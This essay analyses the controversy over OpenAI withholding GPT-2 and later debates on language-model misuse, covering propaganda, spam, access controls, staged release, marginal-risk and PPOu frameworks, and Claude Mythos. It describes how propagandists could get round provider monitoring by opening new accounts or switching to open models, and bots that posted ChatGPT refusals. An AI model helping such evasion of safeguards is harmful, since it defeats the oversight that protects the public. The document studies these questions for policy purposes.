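In a 2019 OpenAI report, Solaiman and colleagues observed that social media companies look for malicious accounts mainly through signals other than the text, such as internet addresses, the timing of posts and connections between accounts. They found this somewhat reassuring, and wrote in a footnote that changes in how people generate content would not be enough by themselves "to enable major use".

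Finding an audience was as hard for propagandists in 2023 as in 2021. That difficulty can explain why machine-written propaganda has had little visible effect, but not why propagandists started using the models when they did.

Kapoor and Narayanan thought personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from language models in both fraud and disinformation, because it can persuade people far better than a single message sent to everyone. Since 2025, OpenAI has exposed scam networks whose staff write to each victim for weeks, which bears out the prediction for fraud.

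The two proposed checking whether reports of malicious use would follow the LLaMA leak, but the result was inconclusive. The fox8 bots used ChatGPT and WormGPT used GPT-J, so neither depended on the leaked model.

### Controlled access

OpenAI's controls on GPT-3 stopped some people, and by March 2022 the company had reported cutting off hundreds. But a determined propagandist can open a new account after each ban. Musser assumed that this takes between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average. Musser's calculation suggests that bans hardly affect the propagandist's costs if the provider catches fewer than about one output in 1,000. If three quarters of the model's drafts are usable and the only alternative is writing by hand, the provider would have to catch about one output in 25 to make the model not worth using. OpenAI would have struggled to do that, because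 a misleading post often looks like an honest one.

An open model weakens the controls further, because a propagandist can switch to it. If 70% of the open model's drafts are usable, compared with 75% of the controlled model's, monitoring can add at most $740,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts, while using a model saves about $3 million. CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists?*, Musser's summary for policymakers, concluded that propagandists would probably try services such as ChatGPT first. A roughly 1% chance of losing access with each output might then be enough to push them to open models.

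GPT-J had no controls, so it offers a rough test of how much OpenAI's controls mattered. If they had been the main obstacle to misuse, wrongdoers should have moved to GPT-J. But in March 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan knew of no documented malicious use of models like it apart from a research study, even though GPT-4chan had shown that one person could use GPT-J to flood a forum.

The test isn't clean, because GPT-J was far smaller than GPT-3 and running it took more skill than opening a web page. A propagandist without technical staff had to choose between a good model that OpenAI monitored and a worse one that was hard to run. OpenAI's controls may well have held back people in that position, and the waiting list certainly kept most students out until November 2021. But published reports show no surge in misuse when the list ended, and the surge a year later began on ChatGPT, which OpenAI also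 monitored. The fox8 bots even posted ChatGPT's refusals, so the controls blocked some of their requests but didn't stop the network.

### Misuse that nobody saw

Asaf Cidon, who worked on the Columbia study, said in Digital Terminal's *Over Half of Spam Emails Are Now AI-Generated, Barracuda Research Reveals* that "we can only see the attack, but don't know how it was generated". Early misuse could therefore have gone unnoticed at the time. Researchers should still find it by running a detector over old text, unless people heavily edited what the models wrote.

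Hanley and Durumeric (2023), in *Machine-Made Media*, estimated how much online news was machine-written. They trained a detector on articles from 19 models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, and on reworded versions of machine-written articles. They ran it on 15.46 million articles that 3,074 English-language news sites had published between January 2022 and May 2023. They classed 1,059 of the sites as unreliable because other researchers had found that those sites generally spread false information. On the unreliable sites, the share of articles that the detector flagged as machine-written rose from 0.39% to 2.22%. On mainstream sites, it rose from 0.88% to 1.39%. The release of ChatGPT coincided with a marked increase on unreliable sites and small mainstream ones, but not on large mainstream ones.

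Hanley and Durumeric's detector flagged only 0.39% of articles published on unreliable sites in January 2022 as machine-written, or about one in 250, although GPT-2 had been public for more than two years. They tested the detector at a false alarm rate of 1%, so those flags could all be mistakes. The Columbia study, whose emails also go back to early 2022, found a similar pattern in spam.

So there was no large hidden wave in news articles or bulk email, but there could have been one in short posts, which detectors handle badly, or in text that people had edited, which Hanley and Durumeric acknowledged is hard to detect. Misuse is also discovered some time after it happens. OpenAI published its first detailed cases of influence operations in May 2024, so some of the apparent rise in propaganda reflects when companies began to look for it and report it.

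### Where the warnings differ

Ease of use best explains the delay in essay cheating, since neither reliability nor distribution was much of an obstacle for students. GPT-3 was available without a waiting list for a year before ChatGPT, yet cheating became common only after ChatGPT arrived.

Spammers also began using the models once they became easy to use, but spam text had always been cheap to produce, so they gained little. Cidon told TechRepublic that machine-written spam is not a concern as long as it remains text. Impersonation depended less on language models, since the messages are short and some of the best-known cases used cloned voices.

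How soon propagandists adopt language models may depend as much on the kind of organisation as on the kind of model. Musser noted that firms that sell disinformation have a strong reason to cut costs, and the Israeli company STOIC was among the first operations that OpenAI exposed. Government employees who post as part of their job have less reason to cut costs. By one estimate, the Chinese government posts about 448 million fabricated comments a year, many of them through officials in different offices. Musser speculated that managers might even resist a tool that replaces staff if their department's funding depends on its headcount. Undetected use is also most plausible among these groups, which write short posts and have the skill to hide.

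Fake comments to government fit none of the five explanations well. Weiss showed in October 2019 that the smallest GPT-2 could write them for under $100, and officials have to consider whatever arrives, so a campaign doesn't need to find an audience. Yet nobody has proved that a real campaign has used a language model to write such comments. People who wanted to fake public support had simpler methods, such as programs that tick boxes on a form. A careful campaign's comments would also look like ordinary letters from the public, so the lack of proven cases is weaker evidence that the misuse didn't happen than it is for spam.

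## Hype or prudence: the dispute over withholding GPT-2

When AI researchers began to argue about GPT-2 in February 2019, they had little evidence. OpenAI had published its announcement, some samples and the smallest version of the model, and nobody had misused any of it yet. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, it was the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret on safety grounds. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, harming science through secrecy, and withholding something that others could easily copy.

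### Publicity

Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, was the bluntest critic. The Lowdown's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019), reprinted from The Verge, quotes her tweet calling the decision "Malicious BS". She accused OpenAI of using the claim that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to release" as clickbait, though that phrase came from headlines, not from OpenAI.

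Zachary Lipton, another machine-learning researcher, argued the point at more length in a blog post that Zeus News reproduced. He thought GPT-2 was good work but an ordinary step forward, which any of dozens of strong groups could have taken within a month or two. He thought OpenAI had probably planned the coverage, because the big news stories appeared at the same moment as its own post. He also blamed journalists, who are under pressure to produce more stories and take them from the blogs of famous laboratories. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* offered a duller but more accurate headline, "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator".

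How ordinary GPT-2 looks depends on the test. One researcher quoted by Shevlane joked that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best score on WikiText-103, a test made from Wikipedia articles, by 0.8, "So it's dangerous now". The score is the model's perplexity, which measures how unsure it is about the next word. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

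On WikiText-103, GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity from 18.3 to 17.5. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a program can use a long passage to predict a word, GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity from 99 to 8.6, and people score about 1 or 2. These figures come from The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, in which Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended the decision. LAMBADA is the more relevant test, because OpenAI was worried about text that stays coherent over several paragraphs. The joke was therefore about the smaller improvement. GPT-2's methods were ordinary, as Lipton said, but its writing was a large advance. Ruder, in *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order*, thought the samples looked extremely coherent "if you're not concentrating", and many people read social media without concentrating.

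The evidence about OpenAI's motives is mixed. The company wanted to influence the coverage. In January 2019 Google researchers had listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar model. Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee whom Shevlane interviewed, concluded that others would soon be talking about this ability and that OpenAI should "try and frame this".

But OpenAI's Jack Clark had argued for selective openness six months before the announcement, in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018). He admitted that it would set research back but thought it worthwhile, and compared the alternative to "saying scientific progress is more important than societal stability". OpenAI was already developing GPT-2 by then, but his argument makes it unlikely that the company invented the worry for the launch.

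Lowe, a doctoral student and former OpenAI intern, pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-2* that the company, then a non-profit, probably got more donations when the press covered its research. He said outsiders could not know whether it mainly wanted influence and money. He said he believed his former colleagues because he knew them, which is little help to readers who don't. Lipton also thought OpenAI's staff might have been genuinely concerned.

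Shevlane explains why the accusation of hype was almost unavoidable. A powerful new ability brings a laboratory scientific credit and also creates risk, so a laboratory that warns about the risk seems to be claiming the credit. University researchers already felt that company laboratories got too much credit because they were better at marketing. They would probably have accused a sincere company of hype too, so the accusation alone is weak evidence that the warning was unjustified.

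### Secrecy and science

Hugh Zhang, an editor of The Gradient and a researcher at Stanford, made the most developed case for publishing the model in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He argued that public awareness protects people from deceptive technologies, such as photo editing, but not from destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons. Stalin had his enemies removed from historical photographs when few people knew this was possible. Photoshop has done little damage by comparison, even though schoolchildren can use it, because everybody knows about it. Zhang concluded that knowledge of a deceptive technology should spread as widely as possible. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

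Zelikman replied that photographs and videos usually support something people have said or written, whereas almost all human communication about the world depends on language. A reader who knows that some comments are fake still can't tell which ones. Sites could require every user to prove their identity, but that would end anonymity online.

Later events support Zelikman on this point. The Zurich researchers' accounts went undetected on Reddit for months in 2024 and 2025, when its users already knew about ChatGPT. Zhang was closer to the truth about the scale of the damage, since nobody has shown that machine-written propaganda caused large harm. But his argument is a stronger case for publicising what GPT-2 could do than for releasing its weights, and OpenAI's announcement had already given the model plenty of publicity.

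Other critics worried that the decision would limit who could do research. Anandkumar told The Verge that it put academics "at a big disadvantage", because models like GPT-2 are expensive to train. According to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, she thought it hurt students and researchers in marginalised communities most. The EFF pointed out that Google had fully published its language model BERT less than half a year earlier, and that BERT had already led to much new research. Because only a few organisations could afford the most advanced work, the EFF thought that one of them abandoning openness on its own endangered the custom for everyone. Six months later Anandkumar's employer, Nvidia, withheld the weights of a model more than five times the size of GPT-2.

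Researchers also resented that OpenAI had let some journalists try the full model before scientists could. A postdoctoral researcher told Shevlane that people learn what a model can do, good and bad, only when many of them try it. A doctoral student at Berkeley agreed, but added with a laugh that once everyone has found out a model is dangerous, "it's too late".

Critics also argued that researchers needed the model to build defences. Vanya Cohen, one of the two students who had copied GPT-2, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding it slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Rowan Zellers of the Grover team held a similar view. Shevlane asked him why publishing Grover with its detector would make the world safer if handing out 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests would make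 it more dangerous. Zellers agreed that the public should not have the guns, but said researchers would need them to design better defences.

*The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compared AI with computer security, from which AI researchers had borrowed many of their arguments for openness. It concluded that openness probably does less for security in AI. A software maker can fix a reported flaw and end the danger from it, but no similar fix stops people from believing plausible prose. The evidence on short posts supports this conclusion. More than three years after researchers got the full GPT-2, the best detectors could not reliably identify the fox8 bots on Twitter. Access did help researchers measure machine-written text in bulk, though.

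Fears about concentrated power look better founded for GPT-3 than for GPT-2, whose weights anyone could download after nine months. In September 2020 Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3. The Gradient's *AI Democratization in the Era of GPT-3* called the licence and OpenAI's decision not to publish the code troubling for anyone who wanted AI to be open to all.

### Copying

Lipton asked what OpenAI could achieve by withholding a model that others would soon have. Shevlane quotes an assistant professor at New York University who was confident that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two.

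The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of training GPT-2 (*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, 2019). OpenAI had trained GPT-2's predecessor for a month on eight graphics processors, the chips used for AI. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed that it would need 80 processors for a month. A rented server with eight processors cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost just over $50,000. He doubled that to allow for mistakes. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a machine to put them in for about $20,000.

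His estimate was good. Two Brown University students published a close copy in August and valued the computing it needed at about $50,000. The critics had expected copying to take one or two months, but it took six, partly because several groups that could have published a copy earlier chose not to. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, still thought staged release had not been very useful because the work was so easy to copy, but she told MIT Technology Review that it might set a precedent.

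Howard also thought the price meant that secrecy would stop small organisations but not the most likely serious abuser, which he believed was a foreign government that wanted to expand an existing disinformation campaign. Such a government could easily spend $100,000. Zelikman, who supported withholding the model, conceded the same problem. Withholding the weights therefore mainly stopped people who could do less damage with them.

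### The case for holding back

Howard had no doubt that people would use such models maliciously. In The Verge he warned that the technology could fill Twitter, email and the web with "reasonable-sounding, context-appropriate prose" that would drown out other speech and be impossible to filter. But he was unsure whether OpenAI should release the model, writing, "Frankly, I don't know." He compared a sudden release to a "zero-day" in computer security, an attack through a flaw that defenders have had no time to fix, and thought a few months of secrecy would give people time to prepare. However, he also thought that only people with the same tools could fight disinformation made with them.

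Part of his warning has come true with later models, which now write a large share of LinkedIn posts but have not drowned out everyone else.

Zelikman was more worried about faked public support than about fake news. A shared template had exposed the fake net neutrality comments of 2017, but GPT-2 could write any number of short comments without one. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, made the same point in a post reported by Packt Hub.

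Max Weiss confirmed the warning about this danger eight months later with an experiment on a federal consultation. He needed only the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had published on the first day, so withholding the larger versions did nothing to prevent the danger.

AI Village's two other examples were weaker. One was bots that "like" or upvote false stories written by people. These bots need no language model, and sites can catch them by their unusual pattern of logging in and out. The other was phishing aimed at particular people, but two data scientists had already built a program in 2016 that wrote such messages on Twitter. AI Village wanted OpenAI to hold GPT-2 back "for a proper review", but also wrote that people should lock up dangerous AI only "after we verify that it's a threat". So its support for OpenAI depended on evidence that OpenAI did not yet have.

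OpenAI's policy staff justified withholding GPT-2 less by the model's own danger than by the need to set a precedent. Clark told MIT Technology Review that if researchers succeeded in building artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most things as well as a person, they would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research. OpenAI was creating some because none existed. Miles Brundage told 80,000 Hours that other laboratories had withheld models before, but that OpenAI had openly given misuse as its reason in order to establish an explicit norm. Cameron thought laboratories had to change their habits while doing so still seemed "a big joke", so that they would be ready in five years, when it would matter.

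This argument holds even if GPT-2 was harmless, so it is hard to refute with the record of misuse. But practising on a harmless model damages credibility if the public mistakes the exercise for a real alarm. In 2020 another researcher quoted by Shevlane warned, about AI in general, that if scientists raised the prospect of human-level AI at every breakthrough, "people will just stop taking us seriously".

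Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, where part of the Grover team worked, applauded OpenAI's intention to design a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". One researcher on Twitter thought OpenAI had made the right decision but explained it badly and to the wrong audience. Lowe cared less about OpenAI's reasons than about what the field did next. He regretted that famous researchers had responded with sarcasm, because students copy such attitudes. He proposed a workshop and a safety checklist for authors.

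### Whether others followed

In August 2019, OpenAI predicted in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that staged release combined with research partnerships would be "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". Shevlane's thesis, based on 42 interviews conducted between 2019 and 2021, is the most thorough test of that prediction. He called the staged release of GPT-2 "a partial success".

Companies were the most willing to follow. Besides Hugging Face, AI21 and Nvidia, which limited what they published in 2019, Shevlane found that the three largest corporate laboratories had quietly held things back:

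| Year | Company | What it held back | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Facebook, with Harvard | A language model with 1.4 billion parameters | None given |
| 2019 | Facebook | A program that beat the best poker players | Cheating in online games |
| 2019 | Microsoft | Code that a chatbot needed to produce replies | Possibly offensive replies |
| 2020 | Google | A chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters | Safety and bias |
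| 2020 | Microsoft | A language model with 17 billion parameters | Risks of generated text, according to Cameron |

Shevlane could not get interviews with the people behind these projects. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep models private, and Cameron had an interest in OpenAI's influence. Google and Microsoft said they held back their chatbots because of bias or offensive replies, whereas OpenAI had warned about deliberate misuse. Microsoft's restriction had little practical effect because one of the chatbot's makers linked to replacement code that others had written.

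The companies' motives also suggest that the new norm was shallow. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2 that publishing a large model before OpenAI did would have been unfair, and that it expected OpenAI to release its own soon. Cameron thought OpenAI had made "a loud enough noise" about harm to change what companies stood to lose. Companies that hold back only for fear of bad press have no reason to continue once the press loses interest.

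Salesforce rejected OpenAI's approach when it published its language model CTRL. It justified this partly by citing a pre-release review by experts at the Partnership on AI, who it said drew on values from across society. Shevlane found that only the Partnership's staff had taken part, not its member organisations. The staff gave Salesforce a list of questions, such as why the researchers might, a year later, regret publishing. Salesforce answered them privately and told Shevlane that the answers were confidential. The staff did not recommend releasing the model, and had asked Salesforce to make their limited role clearer in its paper. Shevlane called this engagement with society "theatrical rather than substantive".

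The Partnership had also organised a dinner with OpenAI in March 2019, where researchers and managers discussed whether companies should check for malicious uses before publishing. They did not agree, although one leader of a major laboratory left keen to look into adding such a check. Peter Eckersley, the Partnership's research director, called staged release "a useful experiment" that had shown how many details a laboratory has to get right. In October, *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), a commentary published by the Washington think tank CNAS, discussed OpenAI's decision.

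Universities were harder to persuade. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations in 2020, and 54% of them had only academic authors. A university department can't easily stop a researcher from publishing. Progress also comes in small steps across many papers, so it is hard to say which model should be the first to be withheld. In 2020 another leading conference, NeurIPS, asked authors to describe the broader effects of their work, much as Lowe had suggested. Many objected that their research was too abstract to have particular effects, and Shevlane thought they had a point, because the conference still judged one paper at a time. Overall he found minor successes and slow progress.

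Companies can enforce a norm because managers review papers before publication, but a company that can withhold a model for safety can also use that power to suppress research on the model's risks. In 2020 Google's reviewers asked its researcher Timnit Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models, and she left the company in the dispute that followed. Google said the paper did not meet its standards, while many outsiders suspected that it wanted to suppress criticism.

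Selling access through an API lasted longer than staged release, and Cohere and AI21 followed OpenAI in doing it. The API also solved a problem that had annoyed researchers in 2019, because they could now study a model without OpenAI trusting them with a copy. But companies that want to sell a model have a commercial reason to keep its weights private, so the spread of APIs is weak evidence that the GPT-2 decision persuaded anyone.

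Cameron predicted in 2020 that within two years it would look "really, really odd" that laboratories had once published everything. The prediction came true for OpenAI's best models, but EleutherAI and later developers such as Mistral made strong models free to download.

### What the delay prevented

A lack of misuse while OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model could mean either that the precaution worked or that it was unnecessary. OpenAI also never said what misuse it expected if it published the full model at once, so nobody can compare its expectation with what happened. The best evidence comes from the three years between the full release and ChatGPT, when no known criminal spam or propaganda campaign used GPT-2.

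If such cases had come to light at an average rate of one a year, the chance of seeing none in three years would have been about 5% (e⁻³), so the true rate was probably lower. Even at one case a year, the delay of four to seven months that Shevlane estimated would have prevented only about a third to a half of a case on average.

That calculation leaves out undiscovered misuse. It also assumes that wrongdoers would have been no more interested in GPT-2 in February 2019, when it was the best text generator in the world and widely covered in the press, than they were later. The abuse of AI Dungeon began within months of the full release, so withholding the model may have postponed that abuse.

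The delay might also have helped by giving people time to prepare. OpenAI's partners used it for research, but there is less evidence that possible targets used it to prepare. Weiss's comments still got through after eight months of publicity about GPT-2, and the agency added its safeguards only in response to them. Howard had predicted something like this, writing that people tend not to take such a threat seriously until they can see it happening.

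The downsides of the delay are just as hard to measure. Some researchers lost time, and the Grover team had to train its own model. Clark, Brundage and Cameron had wanted practice at being cautious, and the delay gave them that, so by their standard it wasn't wasted even if it prevented no misuse.

### The argument of March 2025

Six years later, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden jump from AI that solved toy problems to AI that changed the world. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practice by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress and preferred "iterative deployment", in which it releases each system, learns from how people use it and applies the lessons to the next one.

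OpenAI's post did not call the GPT-2 decision a mistake, since outsized caution makes sense if one expects a sudden jump in AI capabilities. But it implied that GPT-2 itself had not warranted such caution. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, read the post as an admission that some of the 2019 critics had been right.

Brundage, who had since left the company, objected that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it for its caution. He also denied that any of this had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

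What he said in 2019 supports that last point. On the day of the announcement, before the dispute he was later part of, he told 80,000 Hours that people were getting more and more evidence of "a more sort of gradual world". Clark and Cameron did describe the decision as practice for more powerful AI, which resembles the rehearsal in OpenAI's post. But Cameron expected progress to keep accelerating, which is different from a single jump, and a laboratory can have good reason to practise for gradual change too.

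Brundage made the release sound more planned than it was, since OpenAI adopted staged release only three months after announcing GPT-2. But the steps were small. Each version was two to three times the size of the one before, whereas GPT-3 was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them. GPT-2's release fits that description better than GPT-3's.

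Brundage worried more about the future than about the history. He thought OpenAI's post set up a burden of proof under which people with concerns look alarmist and must provide "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before the company will act. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". OpenAI did not state such a rule. It wrote that the best time to act is before a risk fully appears, and that it might limit some future systems to trusted users or test them in controlled settings first.

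## What later risk claims have taken from the episode

Jack Clark judged the GPT-2 episode more harshly than Brundage did. He had left OpenAI in December 2020 and, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, emerged a few months later as a co-founder of its rival Anthropic. In his newsletter in June 2024, Clark compared the announcement with the five years that followed. He wrote that every misuse on the list had happened, but mostly later, with much better systems and with less effect than the team had expected, and that "the internet still has integrity".

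### Clark's lessons

Clark blamed some of the bad timing on how the team had imagined its opponents. The team had asked what an "evil OpenAI", an organisation with the same skill and money, would do with GPT-2. Few such organisations exist, and Clark doubted that even the technical parts of intelligence agencies come close. Misuse spread only once products such as ChatGPT made the technology very easy to use. He concluded that what a laboratory's staff could do with a model is a poor guide to what other people will do with it.

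Clark took another lesson from financial trading, where somebody can be right about a price and still go bankrupt waiting for it to move. He thinks that forecasts based on a good understanding of a technology eventually come true, but that people who forecast AI risks have a poor record on when, at what scale and how severely. That becomes a problem when they use the forecast to justify a rule today. A prediction that spammers will use language models also can't be proved wrong if it has no date, and OpenAI's announcement gave none.

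Clark regretted that the team had run too few experiments, and he also suspected that OpenAI had caused some of the copying it hoped to slow down. He thinks fewer groups would have built similar models if OpenAI had simply published GPT-2, because fewer people would have wanted to prove the company wrong. The Grover team's case gives this some support, since that team had asked for GPT-2 before building its own model. But Salesforce, Nvidia and Microsoft also trained large models, presumably for reasons of their own.

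Clark's last lesson is that nobody can control a technology that gets more than a hundred times cheaper in half a decade. He took a public estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, put the 2024 cost at $250, and doubled both figures to be careful. With or without the doubling, the cost fell 200-fold in five years, or by half about every eight months. At that rate, the cost of copying GPT-2 fell by more than half during the nine months in which OpenAI held back the full model.

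That argument is about matching an old model, however. Two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody had published an open model of its size. A company that withholds its best model can expect a head start of months or perhaps a couple of years, and its value depends on how other people use that time.

By 2024 these lessons had made Clark wary of strong AI regulation. He increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI developers, make large open models harder to release or halt development worldwide, partly because he thought governments rarely give power back. He preferred a few measures that would be good in any future, including one the GPT-2 announcement had already urged, that governments monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. His doubts about licences also suit his company, which might need one. But he conceded that strict rules might become necessary if the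 technology kept improving as he expected, and he asked whether people making confident claims about GPT-4 and Claude 3, himself included, were repeating the mistakes of 2019.

### What a model adds: the case of spam

Clark did not say which experiments OpenAI should have run. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues gave a general answer in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed judging an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of closed models and older tools such as web search. They found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several feared misuses, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

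Their method has six steps. Applied to OpenAI's 2019 warning about spam and phishing, they look like this:

| Step | Spam and phishing with GPT-2 in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A petty criminal emails millions of strangers to sell junk or steal passwords |
| Assess the existing risk | High, since one handwritten template serves for every email, and simple programs can swap synonyms to vary it |
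| Assess the existing defences | Email filters, browser warnings about fraudulent sites, blocked accounts |
| Look for evidence of added risk | People discussed using GPT-2, but OpenAI found nobody building a tool |
| Ask how easily defenders could adapt | Fairly easily where filters judge the sender and the links, less so where they look for repeated text |
| State the assumptions | Criminals have no better model, and nobody reads the emails before they go out |

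The fourth step matters most. Suppose a spammer spends half an hour writing a template, values his time at $10 an hour and sends the email to a million addresses. If twenty people each pay him $100, he takes in $2,000 for $5 worth of writing time. A model that wrote the template for free would raise his profit by about a quarter of one per cent.

GPT-2 could have helped the spammer more by wording every email differently, so that more of them got past filters that look for repeated text. He could not check a million drafts, so he would have to send them unread. Max Weiss had found 48% of the official comments written by the smallest GPT-2 usable. If the same share of the spammer's emails were usable and nobody answered the rest, his takings would fall from $2,000 to $960. To get back to $2,000, he would need about 2.1 times as many emails to get past the filters. That might be possible if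 filters had stopped 90% of his old emails. If they had stopped less than half, he could not make up the loss even if every email got through.

Anyone could have measured GPT-2's effect on spam in 2019 by sending GPT-2 spam and ordinary spam to a few thousand test inboxes. The test would probably have shown that GPT-2 added little to bulk spam. Later AI tools are more useful for phishing tailored to one person because they can look up the target, which GPT-2 could not do. The misuse warning therefore deserves more weight for these later tools, though it deserved little for GPT-2.

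Estimates of marginal risk can mislead if the baseline moves. Suppose each of ten new models makes a fraud 10% more profitable than the previous model did. Each increase looks small, but together they make the fraud 2.6 times as profitable. Comparing every model with the same starting point, such as what criminals could do without any model, avoids the problem.

### Whether anyone will use it

Wrongdoers may not misuse a system even when its marginal risk is large. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposed a way to estimate how likely people are to use a system for a particular malicious purpose. PPOu stands for plausibility, performance and observed use, the framework's three stages. Sastry worked at OpenAI, and both authors had contributed to the 2023 forecast about influence operations.

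Plausibility means that the system can do the harmful task, or something close to it, at least once. Testers usually establish this before release by red-teaming, or playing the part of an attacker. A failed attempt is weak evidence that the system can't do the task, because a different prompt might succeed. In one experiment, a model did better when the prompt began by telling it to take a deep breath. Goldstein and Sastry suggest leaving a safety margin by treating a dangerous task as plausible if the model falls just short of it and further training could plausibly close the gap.

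At the performance stage, researchers measure how useful the system would be to a wrongdoer, including its quality, reliability and cost. They estimate marginal risk by comparing the system with other methods, including doing the work by hand. Observed use is what people do in the real world, which researchers learn from companies' monitoring, journalists' investigations and databases of incidents. These sources miss the most careful wrongdoers but, unlike laboratory tests, can show what wrongdoers want.

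In February 2019 OpenAI had shown that GPT-2 could plausibly be used for fake news and fake reviews. It had not shown this for impersonation, and nobody had yet measured how well the model performed at any of these misuses. OpenAI still put all four of its warnings in one list without telling readers which misuses it had tried.

Who does the testing also matters. Goldstein and Sastry point out that employees know a model best but may play down risks if they think their company wants to release it. Outside testers bring other expertise, but non-disclosure agreements may keep them quiet. An independent body could run the tests instead or oversee them. OpenAI relied on its own staff and university partners to test GPT-2.

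The framework estimates likelihood and leaves severity to other methods. It would have helped OpenAI sort its warnings, but not foresee that the effects would be milder than Clark expected.

### OpenAI stops testing for persuasion

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, for example to swing an election. This kind of danger had headed the company's 2019 list. OpenAI made the change in April 2025, a month after describing its caution over GPT-2 as outsized. It was part of an update to the Preparedness Framework, which explains how OpenAI checks new models for catastrophic dangers such as help with biological weapons. The company said it would rely instead on its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying,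 and on watching for violations after release. In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, OpenAI stopped testing the plausibility and performance of persuasion but kept observing use.

An anonymous safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI gave Fortune the main reasons in favour. He said testers find persuasion hard to measure before release, and that it is a vaguer, more ambivalent danger than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories.

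Oren Etzioni had questioned in 2019 whether GPT-2 deserved "all the fanfare", but he called the downgrade a mistake, given "the increasing persuasive power of LLMs", and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a researcher affiliated with Brookings and other policy institutes, objected that persuasion may be extremely dangerous for some individuals, such as children, even if not for everyone. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were dropping risks from their frameworks just as their systems seemed close to posing them.

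The record of influence operations supports OpenAI on one point. Most of the operations it has exposed failed to find readers, so a persuasion score from a laboratory is a poor guide to the effect of a propaganda campaign. It is a better guide to the effect of private conversations, in which the other person is already paying attention. Scammers rely on such conversations, and a rule against political campaigning does not cover scams. Monitoring after release also misses anyone who runs an open model.

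The update drew wider criticism for a clause in which OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to Goldman and Kahn, it would even consider releasing a model with what it called "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The marginal risk of one more model is small if a rival's is already available, but each release shifts the baseline and makes the next one easier to justify. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called it a faster "race to the bottom". OpenAI had reasoned in a similar way in 2019, when other people's copies helped it decide to publish the full GPT-2, though the stakes were much lower then.

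### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model could find software flaws, and write code to exploit them, better than all but the most skilled people. The company gave access to 11 large partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model.

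The decision drew immediate comparisons with GPT-2. The Decoder called it a return of models "too dangerous to release" and noted that Clark, who had handled OpenAI's communications in 2019, had taken charge of Anthropic's new research institute on the effects of AI in March 2026. The phrase was a loose summary, as it had been in 2019. Anthropic did not use it in the Glasswing announcement, and said there that it wanted people eventually to use models of this class safely and at scale, once it had better safeguards.

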